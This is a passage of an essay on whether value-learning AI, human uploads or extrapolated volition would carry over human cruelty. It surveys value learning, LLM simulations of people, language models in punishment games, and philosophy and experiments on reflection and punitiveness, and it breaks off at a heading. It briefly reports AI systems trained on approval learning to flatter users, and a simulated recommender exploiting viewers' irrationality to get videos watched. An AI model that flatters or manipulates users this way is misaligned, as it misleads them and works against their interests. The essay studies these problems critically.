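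In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose using the drives that people share with other mammals as a starting point for a system that learns human values. They list anger among the deeply rooted mammalian emotions, along with attachment, playfulness and love. If anger were part of the system's starting goals, the system would be less likely to treat an angry punishment as a mistake.

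A more direct approach is to find out why someone values an outcome. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people want many things only as a means to something else. A woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she does not want flu. A learner that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated would have misunderstood her. He therefore writes the value of an outcome, o, as two parts:

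V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for itself. Its impact on another outcome is how much better or worse the person expects things to go in that respect because of it. In Marta's case, a fine aimed at deterrence has an r of 0 and an impact of 15 euros, while a retributive fine has an r of 15 and an impact of 0. A learner that stored only the total could not tell them apart, since both total 15. But if the fine becomes secret, its value for deterrence falls to 0 while its value for retribution stays at 15.

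This is a promising way to separate the two motives, but it works only if people pursue their aims fairly sensibly. If the men in Zurich punished from habit, they would pay for the secret fine even though its r was 0. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a person values something because of a false belief, such as the belief that smoking is harmless.

Different people would supply different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A learner that adopted its programmers' views about which punishments are mistakes would be learning from them as well as from Marta.

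### What people do, say and write

Behaviour has a great advantage as evidence of what people value, because they usually have to give something up to get what they choose. But it also reflects their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong show this with a simulated video recommender that offers each user one of 1,000 videos a day. Some features of a video, such as its genre, match the user's preferences to varying degrees. Others, such as cliff-hangers, appeal to the user's irrational side. A recommender that knew users' preferences and irrationality perfectly, and aimed only to get videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77% of the time. It left users worse off, at −2.4 on a scale where doing something else scored 0. A recommender that always picked the video the user would like best got videos watched to the end only 46% of the time, but its users scored about +3.

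These numbers come from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, and no real viewers took part. The reasoning still applies to punishment. A system that correctly classified Marta's anger as a weakness would also be able to provoke it. If its goal were to hold her attention, it might show her one cheat after another.

Asking people what they want avoids some of this. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that stated ideals are often better than the preferences people reveal in practice. For example, users say they want honest and accurate AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so systems trained on their approval learn to flatter them.

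Violence against children shows how much the choice of evidence could matter. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. The figures count different people, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of hypocrisy. But a system that learned from what parents do would probably learn that hitting children is normal, while one that learned from adults' stated beliefs would learn that most think it unnecessary.

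Stated values are not always gentler than behavior. Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys in which majorities in several countries support religious penalties that include death for abandoning Islam. These respondents openly endorse severe punishment, whereas the men in the Zurich games paid for retribution but showed little sign of it in their stated motives.

Kazeev and Phan therefore propose that AI systems aim for competence, meaning real success at what the user is trying to do, while staying accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. They do not want AI to follow popular opinion, stated or revealed. Beyond meeting these standards, systems could adapt to local values. One objection is that somebody has to choose which aspirations count, and that this choice reflects the values of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan reply that each standard is judged by something other than popular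 preference. Accuracy, for instance, is judged by the facts, and competence by results. They concede that preferring such standards is itself a choice rooted in a tradition.

The floor also seems too low to keep out much of the cruelty at issue. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as authorities applying rules predictably and impartially, and a state that flogged every thief could meet that standard. Hitting one's own children is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. They could reply that hitting children harms their health, so advice to do it would be incompetent. That reply applies to a parent who wants a healthy child, but not to a voter who wants a murderer to suffer, because the suffering is his goal.

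Written text is the third source, and today's language models learn mostly from it. Novelists, judges and diarists often explain why someone took revenge, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. But a learner has to understand what it reads. Gorman and Armstrong imagine a man who was in a fight the night before and searches online to find out whether he should worry that his nose is still dripping. A program that counted symptoms might mistakenly record his search as a case of flu.

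### Simulating a thousand people

Researchers now use language models as stand-ins for human subjects, and their tests give some idea of which dispositions such models reproduce. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed test, which the researchers have since updated with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys, took a personality test and played five games for money. The researchers then gave the model information about one person at a time and told it to answer as that person would.

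Given only facts such as age, sex and race, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers on a large social survey, and 72.8% when it was also given the interview and other survey answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations with the added data were quite good.

They were much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.27 with the basic facts and 0.29 with the full information. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues attribute this to hyper-rationality, meaning the simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. None of the five games allowed punishment. But a player who sticks to the most profitable choice would never pay to punish a stranger he won't meet again, so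 the same fault would probably make simulated people less vengeful than real ones.

A simulation can also lose an individual's peculiarities. Park and colleagues confirmed a problem that Peng and colleagues had found with digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. Simulations that used only basic facts about a person agreed with that person 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations that used the full interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time. A simulation of a sadist that used only basic facts would therefore probably resemble an ordinary person.

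The personality test covered five broad traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, but not sadism or psychopathy. The survey results still suggest what might happen to rare traits, because the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. Their standard deviation was 70% of the human figure when people were simulated from basic facts and 87% when they were simulated from full information. Suppose sadism followed a bell curve and the simulations reduced its spread by the same proportions. About 23 of 1,000 real people would score more than two standard deviations above the human average, compared with 2 of 1,000 people simulated from basic facts and 11 of 1,000 simulated from full information. A system that learned from such simulations would underestimate how many people are dangerous.

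Simulations can also exaggerate experimental effects. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, including one on how a wrongdoer's apparent intentions affect blame. Compared with real people, the typical effect was 8.2 times as large in simulations given basic facts and 4.9 times as large in those given full information. So a simulated population might contain too few extreme people and also react too uniformly to a change in the story.

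### Language models in punishment games

Researchers have also put language models into games where players can spend points to punish each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 openly available models. In one game, with rules much like Fehr and Gächter's, four copies of a model played ten rounds, and each copy received 20 points per round.

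Punishment was common in most models, though two never punished. At least one player punished in a median of 97% of runs. That is not obviously more than people punish, since so many of Fehr and Gächter's players did so that nearly every group of four would have included a punisher. The larger difference was in the effect of punishment. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of a player's endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

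One possible reason is that the models punished the wrong players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family and reports that punishment had no useful effect and that the models targeted contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found similar behaviour, which they call antisocial punishment, in Athens and Muscat, but some of the people there were probably taking revenge, and there is little sign that the models hold grudges. Human players contribute less as they find out that others are free-riding, by an average of 0.91 tokens per round in the data Teo used. The Qwen models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Bin Tareaf found a human-like decline in only one of 11 models.

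The models behaved even more strangely in the ultimatum game. People turn down about 16% of offers overall, mostly low ones. When Bin Tareaf presented a fixed range of offers, from 10 points out of 100 up to an even split, two models rejected nearly all of them. Unfairness can't explain this, because an even split is fair. Another model accepted every offer, including 10 points when Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing would earn it 40.

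When models can reward as well as punish, they look kinder than people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared them with human players in a game that allowed both. People's ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.00 to 0.88. The best conventional models contributed about as much as people (18.71 tokens against 18.3), but they sustained cooperation mainly with rewards. The models in Bin Tareaf's study could not reward anyone, which might explain some of their heavy punishment.

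None of these results can be taken as a model's settled values. Listing two possible actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models, and telling the models to be self-interested eliminated cooperation in two others. The models may also be reproducing accounts of famous experiments from their training data. When refusing an offer earned 40 points, one model began to reject offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. That threshold is close to the one people use in the ordinary game, but accepting less than 40 lost the model points under the new rules.

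### Does training explain it?

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and usually to be helpful and harmless. This later training might explain why models prefer rewards and underplay human vengefulness.

The best evidence comes from Teo, who compared models before and after instruction training while varying their size, their randomness and the wording of the game. Training raised first-round contributions and affected them more than any other setting he varied. He suggests that it gives models a cooperative starting point. But the games had no punishment, and training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to be harmless. The comparison supports the idea that training makes models more generous, but doesn't show that it makes them less spiteful.

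Other kinds of training may push models in a different direction. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the highest punishment-to-reward ratio, 0.88, came from a model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, while no conventional model had a ratio above 0.50. Models with this extra training also tended to become free-riders. Someone hoping for a faithful copy of human values is unlikely to want models that move towards the human balance of punishment and reward while becoming less cooperative.

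Bin Tareaf's and Teo's models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models may behave differently. A proper test would have the same large model play a punishment game before and after safety training, and record whether it punished free riders, contributors or both. If the model were much more vindictive before safety training, developers would know that it had picked up vindictiveness from human writing and that safety training was suppressing it.

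## Would ideal reflection remove the wish to hurt?

Extrapolation might remove some of the cruelty that an upload or a value-learning AI had inherited from people. Anyone who relies on this has to believe that most wishes to hurt would disappear on reflection. Nobody has put a mind through such a process, so both sides rely on argument.

### Why cruelty might not last

Much hatred depends on factual beliefs. A man who wants to punish an ethnic group for ruining his country's economy loses his reason for punishing them if he learns that they didn't ruin it. Habryka relies partly on this in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He thinks hardly anyone would choose to keep false beliefs that greatly affected what they did with the future, because true beliefs are so useful.

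In a comment objecting to an essay on fanaticism, Habryka adds that most people who join violent movements give up or soften their views once the people around them do. The essay had counted 200 to 250 million Christians as ideological fanatics, based on support for ideological violence, and described fanatics as essentially impossible to correct. Others replied that they had met such fanatics, and that a movement can keep its members for as long as it controls their surroundings. Habryka is probably right about most members. But someone who drops a hatred because his neighbours do is following them rather than the evidence, and he might take it up again in other company. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, partly because it can make them nicer, so whoever designed the process would have to decide what company to give each person.

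Other cruelty is a response to danger. If dictators crush their rivals mainly to survive, as Habryka argues, a Putin who no longer had to hold on to power could stop. He would still enjoy admiration, but his admirers would not have to suffer for it. One commenter traces much anger and malice to feeling unsafe in some way. Some people can stand up to others only by ceasing to see them as people. Others mistreat a partner because they fear the partner would leave if not dependent on them.

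If this is right, safety alone would remove a good deal of cruelty. Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as they grew more secure, which is evidence against it, although no dictator has been as safe as the Putin in Habryka's thought experiment. Someone may also come to value ruthlessness for its own sake after years of needing it. Habryka expects reflection to undo such habits, because people get bored, imagine how things might have gone otherwise and try not to let accidents of their history determine what they care about. Some people do this, but others are proud of how their history shaped them.

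People also disown some of their own wishes. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what people wish they were. He wants extrapolation to aim at the humane. Better self-knowledge would help people recognize the wishes they would disown. In an example from Arbital, you want to outlaw green shoes and believe your motive is kindness, until you see from a printout of your emotions how bitter you are towards people who wear them.

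Yudkowsky answers the objection that most people are rotten by saying that whoever makes it must be comparing people with something better, and that this ideal also came from a human mind. Extrapolating human values would mean looking for that ideal. This is a good reply to someone who is ashamed of humanity, but other people have different ideals. A man who admires his grandfather for never forgiving an insult may wish he were more like him. If so, making him more the person he wished to be would make him more vengeful.

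Yudkowsky saw the danger and asked what would happen if only 20% of people cared about niceness or would come to care about it when extrapolated. He doubted that most people had no wish at all to be better, but he was relying only on intuition and called his own reasoning worthless.

### The Caligula who makes no mistakes

All these arguments depend on reflection having something to correct, such as a false belief, a fear or a conflict between desires. In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard described a character who has none of these. His "ideally coherent Caligula", named after a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows every relevant fact, reasons without error, has no conflicting wish and isn't ashamed of himself, so he would still want this however long he reflected.

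The philosopher Sharon Street discussed Caligula in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons come from what he already values and what follows from it, given the facts. Street accepts that, on this view, a perfectly coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people. She tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out how strange he would have to be. A real cruel emperor also wants things like company, safety and praise, and his cruelty gets in the way of some of them. On her view, everyone else would also have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, based on their own values.

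Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard deny that anyone fully rational could be like this. Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what you have reason to do is what a fully rational version of you would want you to do. For him, being fully rational requires true beliefs, valid logic, and a search for general principles that justify your particular desires. You also have to drop the desires that don't fit those principles, much as you might drop a hunch that clashed with everything else you knew. Smith expects people who did this thoroughly to end up wanting the same things for the same circumstances. Caligula would have to explain why he should cause pain in other people but avoid it himself.

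Caligula could answer that he cares only about other people's pain, and that his own pain distracts him from causing it. A set of desires governed by a single desire is about as unified as it can be, and most kind people's values are much less unified. Smith's method would rule Caligula out only if the principles had to treat everyone's pain alike, and Caligula has no reason to accept that. Smith allowed that people's desires might not converge, and he thought that if they didn't, there would be no reasons of the kind he was describing.

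Korsgaard, whose work Gibbard was criticizing, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that when you act on a desire you treat it as a reason, and that you can do this only if you value yourself as someone able to choose. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can't hear his words as mere noise. You realize that you would object and that your objection would give your tormentor a reason to stop, so you have to admit that the stranger's objection gives you a reason to stop.

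The argument's weak point is its claim that anyone who objects to being tortured must think the objection gives the torturer a reason to stop. Caligula can understand the stranger perfectly and know that he would shout the same thing in the stranger's place. But he could want the torturer to stop without thinking that his shouting gave the torturer a reason to.

Even if Smith or Korsgaard were right, much would depend on how engineers defined reflection. A Caligula with all the knowledge, arguments and self-control on Arbital's list could read *The Sources of Normativity* and remain unmoved. Engineers could add a rule that nobody counts as fully rational unless they give weight to everyone's pain, but then the engineers would be supplying the concern for others, as they do when they write values by hand.

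The example shows that reflection can't guarantee kindness, but not how many real people resemble Caligula. Real sadists have friends, plans and sometimes shame, and in laboratory experiments their mood got worse after they acted aggressively, so on reflection they would have many reasons to reconsider their cruelty. Habryka accepts that minds like Caligula's could exist and argues only that they are rare.

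Universal agreement might not be reassuring either. A commenter in *(Yes, CEV is most likely better than nothing but...)* considers the possibility that his extrapolated wishes matched Hitler's. Their disagreement about killing Jews would then make no difference to the result, so he could not count on his own opposition to prevent the killing.

### Knowledge first or self-control first

Where a person ends up may depend on the order in which he changes (path dependence). A May 2026 reply to Habryka illustrates this with Hitler. Suppose he first gains perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology. He learns that the Jews did not cause the troubles he blamed on them, and his hatred loses its basis. Now suppose he instead first gains the power to rewrite his own mind. He realizes that his values might drift and make him more like the people he hates, so he makes his hatred permanent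 before he learns anything else.

Let K stand for learning the facts and L for locking in whatever one currently values, and suppose the hatred rests entirely on a false belief:

- K, then L: hatred → no hatred → no hatred, permanently
- L, then K: hatred → permanent hatred → permanent hatred

In the second case, he ends up knowing that his reasons were false and hating anyway.

MinusGix, a programmer who answered this argument, thinks an extrapolation that allowed this would be botched. Someone with enhanced abilities could find better ways to protect his values than locking in a belief regardless of the facts, and even an ordinary person could ask an AI for help. It also seems pointless to lock in a wish that only serves some further aim. If Hitler hated Jews because he thought they harmed Germany, keeping the hatred after learning that they didn't would not help Germany.

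But people can't always tell which of their wishes are means and which are ends, and some would have reasons to lock in a belief or wish before reflecting on it. A believer who thinks that losing his faith would send him to hell would think it reckless to examine the evidence before protecting that faith. A commenter on Habryka's essay described a similar trap, in which someone obsessively hates a man called Bob and sees that Bob would suffer less if he let go of the hatred. He can't bear that, so he chooses a way of reflecting that preserves the hatred. Habryka thought this looked like a dysfunctional loop rather than something people would endorse. The commenter agreed that some people would be happy to be rid of such hatred, but thought that others would identify with it too strongly to let it go.

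Values can also shift in steps too small to alarm anyone. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a fortune to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder. Gandhi has reason to accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very reluctant to kill. But he would then be a little less reluctant to kill when he considered the next pill. If each pill removed 1% of his remaining reluctance, 37% would be left after 100 pills and 5% after 300.

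One protection is to keep a copy of your earlier self with the power to undo changes. Trying out changes for both short and long periods would catch sudden mistakes as well as slow drift. But a veto protects whatever values the earlier self had. It might stop Gandhi from becoming a murderer, but it would also stop a vengeful man from learning to forgive if his earlier self thought forgiveness was weak.

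Yudkowsky's proposal deals with part of the problem. The AI would consider many ways a person might develop and measure how unpredictable the outcome was, which he calls spread. Wishes with a large spread would count for less. If half of Hitler's possible futures ended in hatred and half did not, his extrapolated wishes would carry little weight on that question. This helps only if somebody runs such a procedure, because a ruler or an upload who modified himself would develop in only one of the possible ways.

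Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they may lead to different results, and that there may be no fact about which one is correct. He imagines a vastly more developed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", and wonders how far he should defer to it when its wishes might strike him as alien. He thinks people at some point have to choose what to trust rather than discover it.

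Suppose a judge would become merciful if he began by studying offenders' childhoods, and severe if he began with victims' testimony. Then there may be no single answer to what he would want on reflection. Yudkowsky suggested extrapolating people in the way they would wish to be extrapolated, but a severe judge might choose to start with the testimony. Yudkowsky accepted that the process could have several self-consistent endpoints and did not mind, as long as they were good places to live.

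### People who would never reflect

In a comment on Habryka's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that Putin would very likely not reflect on anything crucial, even if he controlled an obedient superintelligence. People dislike changing their minds, and they may not listen to an AI that contradicts their convictions or implies that they are bad. Another commenter expected narcissists to find reflection painful and seek more admiration instead.

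Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and probably doesn't want to die. Over decades or centuries he could make himself smarter as slowly as he liked, and he would have to work hard to stay the same. But as another reader pointed out, he could become much more intelligent without questioning his values. Intelligence helps with almost any aim, including revenge, so a ruler has an obvious reason to want more of it. He has no such reason to ask whether his aims are good, and he has a reason not to ask if he suspects that the answer might change them.

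Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, makes a more general objection in *Morality is Scary* (2021). He argues that many alignment researchers assume people know they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way out of it. He thinks this is true of moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but of few others. Drawing on Will Storr's *The Status Game*, he describes morality as largely a competition for status, in which people gain status by showing devotion to their group's rules. If those rules call for punishing outsiders, the people most eager to punish gain the most status. With more time and power, people might then compete harder instead of reconsidering the rules.

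This objection applies most strongly to uploads and to AI systems that simply obey a ruler, because nothing obliges the upload or the ruler to reflect. With CEV, the AI would work out what a person would want after reflection, whether or not he would ever reflect. But it would have to imagine changes he had never asked for, and the result might be what a different, more philosophical man with his memories would want. Yudkowsky thinks the matter is settled among humans if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He holds a powerful AI to a different standard, because he thinks an AI that warned Fred against a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway would not be helping Fred.

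Habryka's argument assumes that Putin has a well-aligned AI to keep him from stupid mistakes, and he concedes that most worlds in which Putin came to power would probably be "much dumber" than that.

### What reflection could offer a sadist

Shame might lead some sadists to give up their pleasure in cruelty, and a sadist without shame might discover that he only ever wanted the feeling. A commenter on Habryka's essay separates wishes people would drop if acting on them stopped feeling good, such as watching films, from wishes they would keep, such as looking after their children. The commenter puts enjoying power over others in the first group. If a sadist felt awful every time he dominated someone, he would probably stop, and if he could have the good feeling without a victim, he might not need one.

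Habryka was sceptical, because the same reasoning would turn every wish into a wish for a pleasant feeling, and he doubts that most people would choose a life of nothing but pleasant feelings. Extrapolation also replaces false beliefs with true ones, so a fake victim would stop satisfying a sadist if his pleasure depends on believing that the victim has suffered, as Chester and colleagues found. Engineers might still be able to produce the pleasure directly in the brain. A sadist who accepted this would be harmless, but turning it down would show that he wanted real suffering.

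Reflection might even make sadism worse. Another commenter expects that people who enjoy torture would find beauty and depth in it and experiment with new kinds of cruelty, much as others explore art. Habryka agrees that an active wish for torture is much harder to be optimistic about than hatred of particular people. But he says very few people have that wish, so his optimism here depends on how rare they are, not on what reflection would do to them.

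### Retribution and the wish for hell

Reflection can correct more when someone wants retribution, because that wish rests on beliefs about who committed the crime and whether the offender could have acted otherwise. Complete knowledge would settle who did it, so a fully informed avenger would at least stop hurting innocent people by mistake. Whether the offender could have acted otherwise is partly a philosophical question. Even if neuroscientists traced every cause of a murder, many philosophers would still blame the murderer, because they think people can be responsible for acts that have causes.

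Whether wrongdoing merits pain may be an even harder question. A comment on Habryka's essay describes someone who values the feeling of heat in his mouth and then learns that it can come from either temperature or spice. He could consistently go on to value temperature, spice, both or neither. Likewise, a person who wants justice may never have asked whether he wants the offender to suffer, to understand what he did, or to lose what he gained. Either suffering or understanding seems to satisfy many people, so they might settle for understanding once they noticed the difference, but logic alone would not require it.

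Thinking hard about punishment does not always make people more lenient. Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in prison. The execution could hardly protect or deter anyone in a society that was about to disappear. Kant was not ideally informed, and he might have changed his mind if he had lived longer, but his retributivism was a considered view rather than a passing anger.

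Habryka thinks that it would take a very strong commitment to go on believing in hell while knowing everything there is to know about the world. Thane Ruthenis replied that someone might still want hell to exist after he stopped believing in it. A zealot may begin by wanting sinners to burn because God wants it, and come to see their burning as part of a just world. If he then learned that there was no God, he might still want them to burn. Another commenter went further, arguing that someone whose extrapolated wishes ruled the universe would in effect be a god. If he had always thought that a god may send people to hell, he would see nothing to reconsider.

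Believers would probably react differently to losing their faith. The mother who prays that her son will escape hell would be relieved to find that it does not exist. Without God, there would be no divine justice for Aquinas's blessed to rejoice in. A more worrying case is the believer who takes comfort in the thought that murderers who die unpunished will be punished in the end. His wish to see them punished may not come from his religion, and losing his faith would leave it unsatisfied. A good test would be to ask him whether he would want someone to build a hell if there were none. MinusGix doubts that anywhere near half of humanity would want a biblical hell even now, and doubts even more that they would want one if they knew more.

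### Giving a callous person something to care about

To reform a callous person, reflection would have to give him a concern he lacks, rather than remove a wish as it would for a sadist or an avenger. Some people are indifferent out of ignorance, and a man who has never thought about what happens in a slaughterhouse may care once he knows. Others already know and still don't care. One commenter on Habryka's essay expects a psychopath to stay indifferent however much he learned, because knowing that someone is suffering is different from minding it. The commenter worries more about indifferent rulers than about sadistic ones, since a ruler would be indifferent if he simply kept the narrow concern that most people have today.

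Habryka replies that people have no reason to create large numbers of beings they don't care about, and that even a tiny amount of concern would lead a powerful ruler to avoid causing suffering if he could do so by giving up almost nothing. This is a good reason to be more hopeful about callous people than about sadists, who want suffering and so would resist preventing it. But the argument fails for anyone who has no concern at all for some group. Habryka thinks such people quite likely exist, though he doubts that anyone is indifferent to everybody. A ruler who was indifferent to some group might allow it to suffer for the sake of a slight preference. For instance, he might like wild nature as it is and not mind what the animals go through.

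### How different people are underneath

According to a guess in the May 2026 reply to Habryka, between 5% and 50% of people value the suffering of others for its own sake and would still do so with godlike knowledge and power. MinusGix objected that this estimate combines two groups. The first would take revenge on particular enemies but otherwise want a good world, and is perhaps 5% to 50% of people, though MinusGix doubted it was even that large. The second would want suffering on a large scale. MinusGix put it below 5%, arguing that otherwise "the world would look very different". Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin would not fill the future with people to terrorize.

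These are all guesses. The present state of the world is weak evidence, because most people who would like to see mass suffering lack the power to cause it, and powerful people have not reflected in anything like the way Yudkowsky imagined.

The lower guesses also assume that people's underlying values are much alike, which Carlsmith questions in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI whose values differed only slightly from human ones could create a world that people would find worthless, because pursuing goals to the extreme with great power magnifies small differences. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of two human beings. If so, two people who seem equally decent today could want very different worlds after reflection, even if neither was a sadist. Carlsmith does not claim to know that people differ this much, but anyone who fears small differences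 in an AI's values has to explain why such differences between people would be harmless.

Habryka does not think all minds converge, and he allows that humans might diverge radically from one another as they reflect. He still expects the extrapolated wishes of nearly any human to be better than those of an animal or a current language model. He wondered whether a simple survey could measure how many people would want to keep believing false things, and said his case would be harder to make if that wish survived reflection.

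## What happens to punitiveness when people learn more, wait or deliberate

Researchers have checked whether people want to punish wrongdoers less after a course of lectures, a ten-minute wait or a weekend of discussion. Each experiment tests one part of extrapolation on a small scale, since nobody can give a person complete knowledge or several centuries to think.

Most of these studies measure punitiveness, meaning how severe a punishment people favour, rather than their reasons for favouring it. A fall in punitiveness therefore doesn't always mean that people want retribution less. For example, someone who supports long sentences as a deterrent may change his mind if he learns that they don't deter crime.

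### Lessons about the death penalty

In 1972, when the US Supreme Court halted the death penalty in *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that opinion polls were a poor guide to informed opinion, because most Americans knew little about how the death penalty worked and would reject it if they knew more. He did not expect information to sway people who wanted executions as retribution. Cochran's *The Marshall Hypotheses* describes the flurry of research that followed.

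In an early test, Vidmar and Sarat (1976, *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*) had people read essays about the death penalty. Information about its effects reduced support, though less among people with retributive views.

The criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues tested the effect of giving people much more information. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (Bohm, Vogel and Maisto, 1993) followed up 120 students who had taken a college class on the death penalty, with lectures, videos, discussion and a guest speaker. The students' general opinions of the death penalty changed significantly during the class, but the change did not last. According to *More Than Ten Years After*, students' support fell after the class, was back at its original level two to three years later, and was slightly above that level after more than ten years. Their answers to questions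 about their own involvement in the death penalty did not change significantly at any point.

Even the initial fall may overstate the effect of information. The assigned textbook was by Hugo Bedau, a philosopher and prominent opponent of the death penalty, and some students may have given the answers the course seemed to favour. Students who choose a class on the death penalty may also be unusually open to changing their minds about it.

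The evidence on Marshall's exception is mixed. In an earlier classroom test, also titled *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, knowledge had little effect on people's support to the extent that their support rested on retribution. Bohm and Pazzani later revisited the question under the same title, comparing students in a death penalty class with students in a different criminal justice class. Supporters did not change their minds, whether they scored high or low on an index of retribution. Marshall would have predicted this only for the high scorers, so retribution can't explain the result. In another course, retributivists changed their attitudes about as readily as everyone else.

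These conflicting results make more sense if the kind of information matters. A retributivist has no particular reason to care that executions are expensive or fail to deter murder, but he should care if courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death. *Executing the Innocent* reports that information about such mistakes reduced support for the death penalty at every level of initial support, even though many participants were probably retributivists. These results are preliminary, and they concern a flaw in how punishment is carried out. A retributivist could oppose executions because courts make mistakes and still want every guilty murderer to die. He would lose that objection if an AI could identify murderers with certainty.

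Information can also make people more punitive. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis*, researchers gave each of 187 undergraduates information that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Students who initially opposed it became significantly less opposed, while those who initially favoured it showed no significant change. Marshall assumed that all the facts supported one side. Full information would include the arguments and evidence on both sides and details of what murderers did to their victims, and nobody has shown that learning all this would make people more merciful overall.

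### Doubts about free will

People might punish less if they came to doubt free will, and so doubted that offenders could have acted otherwise. In 2014 the psychologist Azim Shariff and colleagues reported four studies that supported this. People with weaker belief in free will were less inclined towards retribution, but no less inclined to punish for practical reasons. Reading a short text about how the brain produces behaviour, or taking an undergraduate neuroscience course, also reduced people's support for retributive punishment.

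Other psychologists had reported that people became less helpful, cheated more and behaved more aggressively when their belief in free will weakened. If both findings were right, reflecting on free will might make people both more lenient towards wrongdoers and more likely to do wrong.

Neither effect has held up well. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022) is a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished experiments matters because researchers are more likely to publish those that worked. Texts and exercises that argued against free will weakened people's belief in it and strengthened their belief in determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. But the meta-analysis found no evidence of further effects, including on punishment. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues likewise found that professional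 judges did not recommend milder punishments after reading a text that weakened their belief in free will.

*This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) offers a plausible explanation: blame depended on whether people thought the particular person they were judging had a choice. In the first study, threatening people's belief in free will had no effect on how much they blamed or punished others. In the second, six different threats to that belief had no effect on blame.

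We can't yet conclude that accepting determinism would leave an idealized person just as vengeful, because a few minutes' reading may change how someone answers a questionnaire about free will without changing how he sees other people. Full knowledge would also include detailed facts about individual offenders, which could matter more than any general theory. A judge who learned that a tumour had destroyed a murderer's self-control might well blame him less. But he would also learn about murderers who had normal self-control and chose to kill, and he might blame them more.

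### Ten minutes, or a day

Anger often fades, so waiting might be enough to remove some wishes to retaliate. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, where a player can reject a low offer, giving up money to punish the person who made it. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that players rejected over 80% of low offers when they answered straight away, but only 20–40% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

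Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, people under time pressure accepted fewer unfair offers than people with more time. In the other, by Neo and colleagues, people accepted more unfair offers after a compulsory pause.

A longer wait did not always reduce rejections, though. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment in which players had 24 hours to cool off. Some played for cash, and others played for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, meant to imitate high stakes. Lottery players rejected fewer unfair offers than cash players to begin with, and fewer still after the wait. The wait made no difference among cash players. The gap between the two versions was especially large among players with lower cognitive abilities.

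The lottery result suggests that a delay may work partly by reminding people of what revenge would cost them. A player with a chance at a large prize has more to lose by rejecting an offer, and a day gives him time to notice. If so, players who accept after a pause may still want the other player to lose the money, but have decided that revenge isn't worth the money they would give up. This would make the delay studies a poor guide to powerful uploads and rulers, who could lose almost nothing by punishing people. In a more informative experiment, players could reduce an unfair proposer's earnings without losing any of their own, and the experimenters would check whether fewer players did so after a wait.

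People also don't always calm down during a delay, as shown by the students who kept brooding about the cheat they had punished. A ten-minute pause with a stranger's money at stake is poor evidence of how a much longer pause would affect a grudge.

### A weekend in Manchester

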